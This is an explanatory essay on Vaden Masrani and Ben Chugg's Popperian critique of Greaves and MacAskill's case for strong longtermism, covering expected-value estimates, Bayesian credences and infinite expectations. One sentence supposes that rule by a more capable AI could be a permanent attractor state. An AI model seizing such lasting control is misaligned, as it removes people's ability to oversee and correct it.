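# Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg's Popperian case against longtermism

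## Strong longtermism and Popper's philosophy before December 2020

Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg are critics of strong longtermism, the view that, in the most important decisions we face, the best options are those with the best effects on the far future. In December 2020 they began publishing criticism of it on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time. They argue that calculations of the far future's value are meaningless, and that nobody can foresee the course of history because it depends on knowledge that nobody has yet. They want people to work on problems that already exist.

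Both critics use probability in their research. Masrani wrote *A case against strong longtermism*, the post that opened the exchange, as a graduate student in machine learning at the University of British Columbia, and hoped that the philosophers it criticized would reply. Masrani completed the doctorate in 2023, has worked as a senior research scientist at Huawei Technologies Canada, and now runs Sophia AI, an engineering studio. Chugg, who is listed as a statistics Ph.D. student at Carnegie Mellon University, studies how to measure evidence. In *E-values as statistical evidence*, Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026) argue for the e-value, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if a hypothesis is true, so that a large value counts against the hypothesis. They compare it with older measures, including the Bayes factor.

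The two also host a podcast, Increments. *Explore every episode of the podcast Increments* lists 104 episodes, the first dated 19 May 2020. In *Increments*, Chugg and Masrani joke that they argue about everything except machine learning and statistics. Boyd (2024), in *Brian Boyd podcast on Nabokov and Popper*, describes the podcast as dedicated to Karl Popper and critical rationalism, Popper's account of how knowledge grows.

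### The 2019 draft

Masrani and Chugg criticised *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a working paper by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill from the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. It circulated as a draft in 2019. Greaves and MacAskill argue that in a wide class of decisions, the option that is best *ex ante*, judged on what the chooser can know at the time, belongs to a fairly small set of options whose effects on the very long-run future are best. They also argue that people ought to choose from that set in such decisions. Ordinary morality lets people favour their own projects, but in their view that permission weakens as the stakes rise, much as it did for people in Britain during the Second World War.

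The critics objected most to one sentence in the introduction to Greaves and MacAskill's draft. When evaluating actions, they write, "we can in the first instance often simply ignore" all the effects of the first 100, or even 1,000, years. Near-term effects then serve as little more than tie-breakers. This is a claim about how to rank options, and on their view a life saved tomorrow counts exactly as much as a life saved in a million years. Near-term lives have little effect on the ranking because there are so many later ones. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) revised the wording, the definition and the numbers in *The case for strong longtermism*, but the critics were responding to the draft.

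To compare options under uncertainty, the draft relies mainly on expected value, the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For an action A with n possible outcomes, where outcome i has probability pᵢ and value vᵢ:

EV(A) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

A ticket with a 10% chance of £200 and a 90% chance of nothing has an expected value of £20, which is the average of the possible payouts weighted by their probabilities. Expected value theory ranks actions by this average, so an action with a tiny chance of a prize can rank above one with a nearly certain prize if the unlikely prize is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill point out that long shots do not always rank higher. The ranking depends on the probabilities and the payoffs, and some insurance, for example, is not worth buying.

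Their case rests on two assumptions, one about fact and one about value. The factual assumption is that the future is vast in expectation, with at least 10¹⁵ (one quadrillion) people still to come. They reason that Earth may stay habitable for about 1 billion years, or 10 million centuries. At 10 billion people per century, a civilisation that lasted that long would contain 10¹⁷ people. If that outcome has a probability of only 1% and every other outcome counts as zero, the expected number is 10¹⁵.

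Greaves and MacAskill consider this estimate cautious, mainly because people might settle other planets. If settlers reached 0.01% of the Milky Way's solar systems, and each system held Earth's present population for a billion years, there would be 10²⁴ future people. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of that scenario adds a quadrillion people to the expected total. The estimate is therefore hard to lower, and most of it comes from the scenarios people know least about.

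The assumption about value is that all consequences matter equally, whenever they occur. It rules out pure time preference, which means valuing a benefit less only because it comes later, not because it is less certain. Suppose that a constant population enjoys constant well-being for ever, and discount that well-being by 1% a year. Everything after the first century then amounts to about 37% of the total. (The draft puts the later years at about a third of the first century's amount. This seems to be a mistake, as the ratio is nearer 58%, but it doesn't undermine the argument.) The two philosophers concede that their case would fail with such a discount rate.

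Greaves and MacAskill call the rejection of pure time preference "fairly uncontroversial" and say that they know of no moral philosophers who would defend the alternative. But their footnote cites a survey of experts on social discounting in which only 38% favoured a rate at or very close to zero. MichaelA (2021), a Forum author, observed in the notes *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism” (Greaves & MacAskill)* that even with a positive rate, the far future could still dominate if total well-being grew faster than the discount rate for long enough.

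Under the two assumptions, a 1% chance of a billion years is worth 10 million years in expectation, or 100,000 centuries. An action that improves the long run is therefore better than the best short-run action if its average effect per century is more than one hundred-thousandth of what the short-run action achieves in the coming century.

### Shivani's $10,000

Most actions have no predictable effects after a few decades, and Greaves and MacAskill regard this "washing-out" as the most serious objection to their view. They answer that some states of the world, which they call attractor states, tend to last for a very long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example. A world government might be another, since it would have no rival states to defeat it and could use surveillance to prevent revolt. Rule by an artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than humans might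 be a third, since its goals could be copied from machine to machine indefinitely. If the world is likely to enter one of these states soon, and a donor can shift the odds between a good one and a bad one, the effect does not wash out.

Their example donor, Shivani, has $10,000 and wants only to improve the world as much as possible. They give her three figures to compare.

For AI safety, they suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted grants would cut the probability of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects) caused by AI by 0.001%, or one in 100,000. Multiplying this by 10¹⁵ future lives gives 10 billion expected lives for the $1 billion. They assume that impact rises in proportion to spending, so Shivani's share is one hundred-thousandth of this, or 100,000 lives.

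The calculation for world government has more steps. Shivani gives a 1% probability to a world government arising within a century. Grants of $1 billion, for preventing great-power war and for research on how to design institutions, would raise average well-being under that government by 0.1%, with a 0.1% chance that the improvement lasts until civilisation ends. Multiplying the three percentages gives one in 100 million. Applied to 10¹⁵ lives, that is 10 million lives, of which Shivani's share is 100. Those 100 lives are the sum of very small improvements for an enormous number of people, not deaths prevented.

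The draft's figure for malaria nets comes from the charity evaluator GiveWell, which estimates that the Against Malaria Foundation saves one life for every $3,500 it receives. At that rate, Shivani's money would save about three people.

| Use of $10,000 | Calculation | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 10¹⁵ × 0.00001 × 0.00001 | 100,000 |
| Better world government | 10¹⁵ × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.00001 | 100 |
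| Malaria nets | 10,000 ÷ 3,500 | about 3 |

Some of these results are more robust than others. The AI estimate is about 35,000 times the estimate for the nets, but it treats a catastrophe as the loss of a quadrillion lives. If the catastrophe is extinction, that assumes it is a loss when happy people never come to exist, which many philosophers do not believe. Greaves and MacAskill accept that this premise is fragile, and they include world government partly because that case does not depend on it. But the world government estimate is only about 35 times the estimate for the nets, which MichaelA remarked leaves a fairly small margin for error. If the chance of a lasting effect were 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the estimate for the nets would be higher.

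Greaves and MacAskill say their case needs only one course of action with a reasonable chance of a lasting influence on the far future, so it does not depend on any of these inputs. If Shivani finds every proposal unconvincing, she can pay for research into better ones or put the money into a fund that waits for a good opportunity. This makes the position hard to refute by disputing a single number. It would also trouble readers of Popper more than any other feature of the position, because they want to know what would count against a theory.

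### Credences and Bayesian epistemology

GiveWell's figure draws on trials and on records of what nets cost and how many people use them. Nobody has comparable records of world governments. Shivani's 1% is a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The draft depends on credences, and its use of them rests on Bayesian epistemology, the view that rational belief consists of credences that obey the laws of probability and are updated on evidence.

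The laws of probability require, for instance, that credences in "rain" and "no rain" add up to 1. A standard argument for this is based on betting. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in each would think 60p a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays £1 if it does not. That person would pay £1.20 for the two tickets and receive exactly £1, whatever the weather.

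Under Bayes' rule, the new credence in a claim equals the old credence multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the evidence overall. Suppose someone has a 10% credence that a coin has two heads and a 90% credence that it is fair, and then sees it land heads three times. A two-headed coin would certainly do this, while a fair coin would do it one time in eight. The new credence that the coin has two heads is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.125), or about 47%. After a few more heads, a sceptic and a believer would have similar credences.

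The rule works well there because tosses are easy to repeat and each one bears directly on the question. For a world government that lasts until the end of civilisation, the only evidence comes from analogies, arguments and expert opinion. The laws of probability rule out inconsistent credences, but they are compatible with a starting point of either 1% or 0.01%. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is very little data and that one has "an uncomfortable feeling of picking numbers". They cite a 2018 survey in which AI researchers gave, on average, even odds of the full automation of labour within 122 years, while colleagues who answered a closely related question gave even odds of AI's superiority at all tasks within 45 years. They argue that donors cannot escape the difficulty by buying nets, since the very long-run effects of nets are just as unclear.

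### Popper's alternative

Masrani and Chugg prefer critical rationalism, Popper's view that knowledge grows by guessing and then eliminating errors through criticism and tests. Popper started from an asymmetry in logic. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. He concluded that scientists propose bold theories, try to refute them, and tentatively keep those that survive, rather than building up support for a theory until it is probable enough to believe.

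Popper also argued that scientists should not aim for high probability. "It will rain on Friday and Saturday" contains more information than "It will rain on Friday", so it cannot be more probable. A theory with more content runs a greater risk of being wrong, which is what makes it worth testing. Popper accepted probabilities for dice and radioactive decay, but denied that a numerical degree of belief measures how good a theory is. A Bayesian can reply that scientists may value informative theories and still need credences when they have to act on them, and the dispute here is about action.

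Masrani had already suggested, in the blog post *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, that a critical rationalist would act by creating new options and criticising them. Masrani points out that nothing in physics obliges a decision-maker to use probabilities, and that the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov with an entirely deterministic procedure. Deep Blue assigned no credences, but it did score positions and pick the move with the best score, so it still ranked its options by number, which weakens the example. Creating options is the more distinctive part of the proposal. While Shivani compares the options on a fixed list, a critical rationalist would ask what is wrong with each one, how anyone would notice if it failed, and whether somebody could think of something better.

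In "Utopia and Violence", a 1947 lecture reprinted in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), Popper urged people to remove concrete evils before pursuing distant ideals. He wanted to fight poverty, disease and illiteracy directly, through a minimum income, hospitals and schools. He gave priority to these evils partly because he thought people could agree fairly easily on the worst evils but not on the ideal society. Those who suffer from an evil can describe it, and others can check what they say. He thought argument could not settle disputes between rival ideals, so people who tried to build one would end up using force against those who wanted another.

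Popper came closest to the dispute over longtermism when he said in the same lecture that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations". He added that neither the amount of happiness promised nor the number of generations who would enjoy it improves the argument for such a sacrifice. This directly challenges multiplying by 10¹⁵ in the case for longtermism. But Popper had in mind people who planned perfect societies, and a donor who pays to prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic is trying to remove an evil, as Popper recommended. He also said that all generations have an equal right to be considered, though our immediate duties are to the present generation and the next.

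## December 2020: guessed numbers, present suffering and the correction of mistakes

The Forum post of December 2020 pointed readers to a longer essay on Masrani's website, *against longtermism* (2020). On 26 December Chugg added a companion piece, *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress* (2020). Masrani argued, among other things, that the future has no defined expected size because there are infinitely many possible futures. But most of what the pair wrote that month does not depend on this mathematical argument. They objected to where the draft's numbers came from, and to what people might do, or stop doing, if they trusted those numbers.

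### Guesses beside data

Shivani compares a measured figure for nets with supposed figures for world government and AI safety, and Masrani objects that using the same arithmetic for both hides the difference. Engineers who want a robot to walk also multiply probabilities by values, but they measure the probabilities, and the robot learns the consequences of its actions by bumping into walls. Nobody can test a world government that lasts until the end of civilisation in this way. Masrani thinks taking an expectation makes the problem worse, because it reduces a wide range of possibilities to a single number with no margin of error.

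Chugg complains that nobody can settle a disagreement between two guesses. One person might believe that AI safety work will cut existential risk by 5%, another by 10⁻¹⁹%, and Chugg sees no data that could decide between them. The sceptic may not even gain anything by choosing the smaller number, because someone else can offset any probability, however low, by claiming that more lives are at stake. In the book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that there could be 10⁶⁴ sentient beings in the future. With that many, a reduction of 10⁻¹⁹%, or 10⁻²¹, would still save 10⁴³ lives in expectation.

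Another of Chugg's examples is stronger than Chugg realised. Chugg writes that if $1 billion cut the risk from AI by 0.00001% instead of 0.001%, AI safety would still be more than twice as effective as nets. On the draft's figures, it would be about 350 times as effective, since Shivani's $10,000 would save about 1,000 expected lives if spent on AI safety and about 3 if spent on nets. She would have to lower the assumed risk reduction to about 3 in 10 billion before the two were equally effective.

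Masrani says in a footnote that Shivani could have stayed with the nets if Greaves and MacAskill had assumed 10 trillion future people instead of a quadrillion. He is right about world government, where her estimate would fall from 100 lives to 1, but her estimate for AI safety would still be 1,000.

Chugg called such reasoning unfalsifiable and compared it with astrology. A commenter objected that evidence could lower the estimated number of future people, for example if astronomers concluded that a "great filter" destroys almost every civilisation before it spreads into space. Chugg conceded that the claims are falsifiable in principle and suggested "easily varied" instead, but added that a Bayesian would give the filter only some probability, which could leave the expected number of people vast. The revised complaint is more accurate. Evidence does bear on how many people will live, but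 the expected number hardly changes until the evidence is overwhelming.

Fin Moorhouse, who co-hosts the podcast Hear This Idea, replied that the numbers are very uncertain but not arbitrary, since people can investigate whether space settlement is feasible. He also pointed out that a chain of intermediate questions connects a well-studied health programme to the far future, and asked at what point in the chain credences stop being legitimate. Chugg's essay gives two answers. It describes the difference between GiveWell's estimates and those for AI as one of degree, but a few paragraphs later says that forecasts of an AI takeover are "of an entirely different nature" from trial results. If the difference is one of degree, donors need to know how much to discount a guess, but Chugg says only that scepticism should grow with the number of assumptions.

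Linch, another Forum author, answered Chugg that people can judge forecasters by their track records. Someone whose 10% predictions are badly off, Linch argued, deserves little trust about one-in-10-billion chances. Linch added that people who refuse to give numbers still act on their intuitions, and that it is even easier to lie without numbers than with them. Chugg preferred to evaluate arguments directly, regardless of their proponents' past success. MichaelA pointed out that this is hard on a subject like climate science, where most people cannot check the arguments themselves. Linch accepted that comparing forecasts with outcomes stops being meaningful below some probability, possibly as high as 1 in 1,000. The draft's figure for AI safety, 1 in 100,000, is lower than that.

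Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician by training who agreed with much of the draft, partly sympathised with the demand to compare like with like. He told Masrani that "subjective" and "objective" were not quite the right categories, because GiveWell's estimates also contain judgement. Another commenter cited a fairly arbitrary adjustment for El Niño in GiveWell's work on deworming. Cotton-Barratt's other point is a bigger problem for the draft than for its critics. Shivani compares the long-run effects of AI safety with the short-run effects of nets. This doesn't show that AI safety is better overall, because nobody has estimated the long-run effects of nets, and the children they save may change the size of later populations. Cotton-Barratt took the comparison as an illustration for philosophers. Chugg had not read it that way, and noted that the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder,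 had already put millions into AI safety.

In their June 2021 revision, Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they leave out the long-run effects of bed nets. They write that nets might even be the best way to improve the far future, though they think this unlikely. They also describe a set of guesses under which nets would save more lives per dollar than AI safety. Suppose that there will be only 10¹⁴ future people, that AI has a 0.001% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that $1 billion would remove 0.001% of that risk. Then $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.001 lives in expectation, while $100 on nets saves 0.025.

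The argument's defenders have said which guesses would make it fail. They consider those guesses unreasonable, but admit that the issue is contentious and that no hard quantitative evidence exists on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. Their main estimate of the future population also rose from 10¹⁵ in the draft to 10²⁴ in the revision, which shows how easily such a number can change. To their credit, they added a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, on which AI safety is still more cost-effective than bed nets, but their own examples of asteroid detection and pandemic preparedness are less so.

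### Favouring the present

Greaves and MacAskill assume that a benefit counts just as much if it comes later. Masrani replies that people ought to favour the present, because the more distant a benefit is, the less likely it is that anyone will be there to enjoy it.

MichaelA (2021), in *Thoughts on "A case against strong longtermism" (Masrani)*, answered that this is not pure time preference, which would mean caring less about a later benefit even if it were certain to come. The draft already allows for doubt about whether the benefit will come, since its estimate of a quadrillion people assumes only a 1% chance of a billion-year future.

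In a reply to Masrani, Elliott Thornley imagined a villain who plants a time bomb in a classroom, set to kill 30 children in a year. If the villain then reveals that the bomb will kill 30 children in ten years instead, Thornley argued, nobody should be less horrified. Thornley also borrowed an example from the philosopher Toby Ord, in which a discount rate of 1% a year makes one death 6,000 years from now matter far more than a billion deaths 9,000 years from now.

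MichaelA and Thornley are right about the assumption, but the chance of extinction can still count against the draft's other premise, that the future is vast. If humanity faces a 0.1% risk of extinction every year, for ever, it can expect to last about 1,000 years, which at 10 billion people per century means 10¹¹ future people. Shivani's estimate for AI safety then falls from 100,000 lives to 10, and her estimate for world government to one-hundredth of a life. Greaves and MacAskill can answer that even a 1% chance of civilisation outlasting its dangers restores their estimate of a quadrillion future people. The disagreement is then about whether anyone can justify that 1%.

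Masrani also objected on moral grounds that if people are permitted to neglect the next thousand years today, they will be permitted to do the same tomorrow, since there will always be another thousand years. MichaelA replied that strong longtermism depends on facts about the present that may not last. If civilisation settled into a state that later people could hardly change, the case for focusing on the far future would become much weaker.

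Masrani then told MichaelA that the central point was that longtermism treats present suffering as inconsequential, and quoted Popper's view that nobody may treat one generation's misery as a mere means to the happiness of later ones. This is a moral principle about what people owe one another, and it would hold even if the future were certain. MichaelA doubted that it counts against longtermism in particular. In the same passage, Popper says that we should never balance one person's misery against another's happiness. If that forbids leaving some people without help in order to help others, it also condemns GiveWell's choices. If it forbids only causing misery, donating to AI safety violates it no more than donating to buy bed nets does.

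A duty to one's contemporaries would be easier to defend than a discount rate. In the revision, Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that some plausible accounts of partiality give more weight to people alive now, but they doubt that the extra weight is large enough to defeat their argument.

### Attention and the correction of mistakes

Chugg's main argument doesn't require favouring the present. He agrees with Greaves and MacAskill that time is morally irrelevant, but says it matters for solving problems.

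Chugg starts from the idea that solutions usually bring new problems. Painkillers led to an opioid epidemic, and the internet led to social media addiction. He counts this as progress because the new problems are typically less severe, but people have to notice them and respond. He thinks morality develops the same way. Nobody could have foreseen the need for an eight-hour working day before the industrial revolution, or factory farming 1,000 years ago. Future problems will depend on solutions nobody has found yet, so the best people can do for the future is protect their ability to criticise and correct what they are doing.

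An action whose benefits arrive in 1,000 years gives no useful feedback to the people who take it. Chugg also argues that attention is "zero-sum", so guessing at remote problems takes time away from existing ones. A movement that followed the draft literally would therefore lose its main way of finding out that it was wrong. Chugg quotes Mao Zedong on the incomparable brightness of the communist future to illustrate how a distant ideal can silence criticism, but concedes that the parallel is weak.

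Cotton-Barratt accepted much of this. He told Masrani to "beware naive longtermism", just as utilitarians warn against naive utilitarianism. He thought an action's effects over the next century matter a great deal, but mainly because of what they lead to. He also thought a world that relieves acute suffering and makes good decisions is more likely to have a good long-run future. Working on problems people can foresee also gives them experience and improves their judgement, whereas attempts to shape futures that are hard to picture may achieve nothing because the feedback is so poor. As a form of triage, he would still put additional resources into neglected existential risks before relieving immediate suffering.

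Another commenter challenged the claim that attention is zero-sum. The commenter argued that present problems supply feedback and a long-term perspective helps people decide which of those problems to tackle first, so each kind of attention makes the other more useful. The commenter estimated that in an ideal longtermist world, more than 90% of attention, and perhaps more than 99%, would go to things that already look like problems. Chugg was "tempted to just concede this" and limited the criticism to attention given to problems that do not exist.

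Cotton-Barratt also concluded that someone certain that longtermism was true could make Chugg's argument, as a warning that longtermists might defeat their own purpose. Chugg said this seemed correct. The argument is therefore better as advice on how to pursue a good future than as a refutation of the claim that the far future matters most.

Chugg's own priorities leave less room for disagreement than the tone of the essays suggests. They include global poverty, factory farming, better decision-making in institutions, and the threats of nuclear war and pandemics, none of which depends on an assumption about the number of future people. In the discussion under Chugg's essay, Masrani said that human extermination by AI was not a "current problem" and that this was the point of disagreement. Chugg was worried about what longtermists' reasoning could justify, and not much about what they were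 currently doing.

People who agree on a list of causes still have to decide how to divide money between them. When commenters asked how Chugg could favour work on nuclear war without a probability, Chugg answered that nuclear weapons exist and have been used, that many countries have them and have threatened to use them, and that Andrew Wiles did not need a probability of success to work on Fermat's Last Theorem. That is a fair answer to someone choosing a research project. But a funder with $1 million has to choose between work on nuclear war and work on malaria, and one commenter pointed out that a grant for nuclear war work looks worthwhile if the chance of war is 1% but not if it is 10⁻¹⁵. Chugg's reasons suggest that the chance is not negligible, which is itself a rough judgement of probability.

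Chugg wrote that long-term causes did not yet dominate effective altruism, but a commenter replied that in January 2018 Open Philanthropy had planned to give more than half of its money to these causes.

### The revised paper and the response

Much of the quarrel stemmed from the draft's sentence about ignoring effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years. When Cotton-Barratt said that Greaves and MacAskill did not mean this, Chugg quoted the sentence to him. Cotton-Barratt reread the passage and told Chugg, in the thread under Masrani's post, that it was "at least confusingly explained, and perhaps confused". He wanted it to say that far-future effects are overwhelmingly what matters, not all that matters, and that people must study nearer effects to predict later ones.

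The introduction and definition in the 2021 revision contain neither that sentence nor the remark about tie-breakers. Greaves and MacAskill now claim that, in the most important decisions people face, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and brings much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future. They add that near-term benefits need not be small in absolute terms. They have softened the language but kept the method of ranking, still holding that people can find the best options by looking "in the first instance only" at far-future effects.

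A less noticeable change bears on Masrani's fear that longtermism could excuse atrocities. The revised argument compares near-term benefits only with far-future benefits that people can obtain without net near-term harm. The case for longtermism therefore does not depend on sacrificing the present, although Greaves and MacAskill present this as a technical restriction, not a moral ban.

Freitas-Groff (2020), in *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism [Technical]*, accepted the critics' warning about utopianism but thought their criticism of expected utility was mistaken. In the discussion of Masrani's post, Freitas-Groff added that a longtermist who tries to avoid very bad outcomes and relies on known base rates where possible need not be a utopian.

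In *Towards a Weaker Longtermism*, David Manheim rejected both the strong longtermists and the anti-longtermist camp, in which he placed Masrani. He argued that ordinary longtermism already calls for overwhelmingly more effort against existential risk than the world makes now. He thought it might call for less than strong longtermism does, but only where there are very strong reasons to think large short-term sacrifices would work.

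A later Forum post, also called *A case against strong longtermism*, lists Chugg and Masrani among its influences. Its author wanted to persuade effective altruists using premises they already accept, and so did not challenge the basic legitimacy of Bayesian epistemology, which Chugg and Masrani regarded as the source of the problem.

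## December 2020 to March 2021: does the future have an expected size?

Greaves and MacAskill's argument depends on the future being vast in expectation. Masrani replied that the future has no expected size at all. This claim drew more replies on the Forum than anything else in the December 2020 essay, and he defended it and the reasoning behind it in two more essays in early 2021.

### Shouted numbers and reordered balls

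Masrani starts by arguing that there are infinitely many possible futures. In one, somebody shouts "1!", in another somebody shouts "2!", and so on through the natural numbers.

He then adapts an example from the physicist David Deutsch. White and black balls alternate in an endless row, and the black balls stand for futures in which a catastrophe has destroyed humanity. Half of the balls seem to be black. But neither colour ever runs out, so someone could rearrange the same balls to repeat two black and one white, and then two-thirds would seem to be black. Other arrangements raise the apparent proportion to four-fifths or five-sixths. If the number of balls were finite, dividing the number of black balls by the total would give the same answer in any order, but here it means dividing infinity by infinity, which has no definite answer.

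Mathematicians do assign probabilities to infinite sets, as Masrani acknowledges. They use a probability measure, a rule that assigns probabilities to sets of outcomes, with a total of 1 over all outcomes. For a point chosen at random between 0 and 1, the natural measure is length, so the interval from 0 to 0.3 has a probability of 0.3. Masrani sees no equivalent of length for possible futures. Without a measure, there are no probabilities to multiply the values by. In the thread under his Forum post, Masrani said that Shivani was comparing 3 lives with "NaN", the computing label for "not a number".

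A commenter called Isaac objected that the universe would end before anyone could finish shouting most natural numbers. Masrani replied that a list of possibilities can include absurd ones, such as a rain of frogs, and that physics is used later, to give the absurd ones a probability of zero. This reply weakens his argument, because if physics allows only finitely many of the shouts, the rest get a probability of zero and add nothing to an expected value. Masrani also needs the premise that nobody should be completely certain about physics. Many Bayesians accept that premise, so the argument can still apply to them.

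### Party guests and dice

Flodorner, another commenter, noted that every non-empty set has a probability measure. The simplest one gives a single member a probability of 1 and everything else zero. Flodorner asked whether Masrani meant that no measure exists, or that people have no way of choosing the right one. Masrani meant the second, and said the lack of data mattered so much because data would give people something to fit a measure to.

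Max Daniel, who also replied at length, addressed both possibilities. Mathematicians have proved that some sets have no well-defined length or volume, but these are strange subsets of uncountable sets, such as the set of points on a line. The set of shouted numbers is countable. Assigning a probability to each number therefore gives a probability to every collection of them, so a measure exists.

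Daniel thought the complaint about choosing a measure would rule out far too much. It would make it meaningless to forecast how many guests were coming to Daniel's Christmas party the next day, because a housemate could walk in and shout any number, so there are infinitely many possible evenings too. In practice, Daniel would ignore the shouting and consider only the number of guests. A longtermist can likewise consider only the number of people alive in a trillion years, then use evidence to guide the choice of probabilities. A physicist estimates whether a radioactive atom will decay in the next ten minutes by using a formula that fits what physicists know about decay, without counting the infinitely many moments in those ten minutes.

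Thornley made the same objection with a die. Someone might shout any number while the die is in the air, yet betting on a 1 is clearly better with a six-sided die than with a twenty-sided one. A commenter who sympathised with Masrani answered that only the six faces matter for the die, whereas nobody can write out the possible outcomes for the whole future. Thornley replied that a longtermist can also use a short list of outcomes, in which humanity either goes extinct before 2100 or does not.

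With this list, Thornley can state a probability of extinction, but not yet an expected size. For that, Shivani also needs the average number of people across the many futures in which humanity survives. The draft avoids this problem by counting only its billion-year scenario. This gives a valid minimum, because no future contains fewer than zero people, so leaving some out cannot make the total too high. It works less well for value, because a future with more misery than happiness has negative value.

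Cotton-Barratt told Masrani that the argument proves "both too little and too much". He said it proves too little because it would collapse if people were certain that the universe was finite, and he doubted that Masrani would then drop his complaints. It proves too much because it would rule out using expected values where they have a good record, as in decisions about seatbelts or financial trading. Chugg challenged him to write out the set of possible futures and a measure on it, even for a universe with a limited lifespan. Cotton-Barratt could not, but said that if time and matter come in finitely many pieces, somebody could do it in principle. He wasn't sure how much this should reassure a person who cannot do it in practice. Daniel thought the challenge was a distraction, since statisticians routinely use a distribution without writing out the underlying set of outcomes.

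Cotton-Barratt agreed that expectations over the future may be undefined and called this an unresolved technical difficulty. He also thought a discount rate would not remove it, because giving some credence to extremely high growth rates can make the sum undefined again.

### When an expected value breaks down

A small example can separate the question of how many futures there are from the question of how valuable they are. If the possible futures are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and future i has probability 2⁻ⁱ, then the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. If the odd-numbered futures are white balls and the even-numbered ones are black, the probability of black is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, or 1/3. Rearranging the balls does not change this, because each ball keeps its probability.

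Whether the expected value exists depends on how much each future is worth.

| Value of future i | Sum to work out | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| i | 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … | 2 |
| 2ⁱ | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + … | infinite |
| (−1)ⁱ⁻¹ 2ⁱ / i | 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … | depends on the order |

All three rows have the same infinite set of futures and the same probabilities. In the top row, the values grow slowly enough for the shrinking probabilities to keep the total finite. The middle row is the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins a prize that doubles with every toss. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains, every possible prize is finite, but the expected prize is infinite.

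The bottom row is the Pasadena game, in which rewards alternate with penalties. *Vexing expectations* (Nover and Hájek 2004) showed that reordering the game's terms can make them add up to anything. In the order given, they add up to about 0.69. If two positive terms come before each negative one (1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + …), they add up to about 1.04. This is the same trick as Masrani's rearrangement of the balls, but here it does change the answer. Since nothing makes one order the right one, the game has no expected value.

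Having infinitely many possible futures is therefore not enough to make expected value undefined. A commenter made this point when Masrani returned to the subject on the Forum in *Proving too much* (2021), adding that two futures would be enough if one was infinitely good and the other infinitely bad. Masrani replied that sets without a measure can also make expected value undefined, but when the commenter asked when anyone would encounter such a set, he agreed that in practice nobody would.

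The example also shows that "undefined" is the wrong word for the future's expected size. A count of people is never negative, and a sum without negative terms has the same total in any order, though the total may be infinite. So once someone has chosen probabilities, the expected number of people is either finite or infinite. If it is infinite whatever Shivani does, she still can't use it to decide which action is better.

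She could put a limit on how much a future can count for. In the middle row, if no future counts for more than 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, the expected value falls from infinity to 51. With a limit of 2¹⁰⁰, it is 101. Cotton-Barratt thought that the long-term effects of people's actions would still matter more than the short-term effects under such a limit. A limit makes the sum finite, but somebody has to choose it, and the expected value depends on that choice.

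MichaelA objected that neither Greaves and MacAskill nor the usual arguments for longtermism rely on infinities. Shivani's calculations do use a finite figure, 10¹⁵, but she gets it by leaving out most of what might happen. A Bayesian who takes every possibility seriously must eventually include what she left out.

### Pizza and the choice of tools

In the essay linked from the February post, *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)* (2021), Masrani presented the Pasadena game as a deeper problem than the shouted numbers, and admitted that he was "shifting the goalpost". The game's expected value is undefined, which makes it an "expectation gap", and any option with some chance of leading to the game has an undefined expected value too.

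His example comes from Colyvan and Hájek, in *Making Ado Without Expectations*, though he names only Colyvan. Someone is choosing between pizza and Chinese food. If there is even a tiny chance that a Pasadena game will follow the pizza, then the expected value of ordering pizza includes that chance multiplied by a quantity that does not exist, so ordering pizza has no expected value either. The same goes for the Chinese food, so expected value theory gives no basis for choosing between them. A Bayesian might want to give the game a probability of zero, but many Bayesians refuse to do this for anything that could conceivably happen.

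Masrani also cites MacAskill, who had said in an interview that infinities break expected utility theory. But MacAskill was talking about infinite amounts of right and wrong, not a long list of possible futures. Masrani's other source, the physicist E. T. Jaynes, warned against careless use of infinite sets but allowed those that are well-behaved limits of finite ones. The probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet that condition.

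One of the commenters on the February post suggested a repair. If both meals carry the same chance of the same game, the diner can ignore the game and compare the meals. The commenter thought this would usually fail, because people know too little about the distant effects of their actions to match the undefined parts exactly, and called the difficulty "pretty catastrophic" for attempts to generalise expected utility theory. In an edit, the commenter allowed that a close match might be enough. Colyvan and Hájek examined two extensions of decision theory for handling gaps, and concluded that both help but neither solves every problem. Another commenter asked why Pasadena games should be more likely in a thousand years than today. Masrani's argument doesn't require that they are, but the question exposes a limit of it, because gaps that affect every choice would also affect the choice to fund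 malaria nets.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson has since made a stronger case that the future's expected value is undefined. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) argues that our evidence plausibly supports a probability distribution over the future's value like that of the Pasadena game, where extreme outcomes in both directions are too likely for the expected-value sum to settle on one value. This argument does not depend on the number of possible futures or on outcomes of infinite value. Wilkinson is less sure that anyone must give the Pasadena game itself a positive probability. It may be overconfident to rule out any particular outcome, but that does not mean people have to take seriously every conceivable gamble over outcomes.

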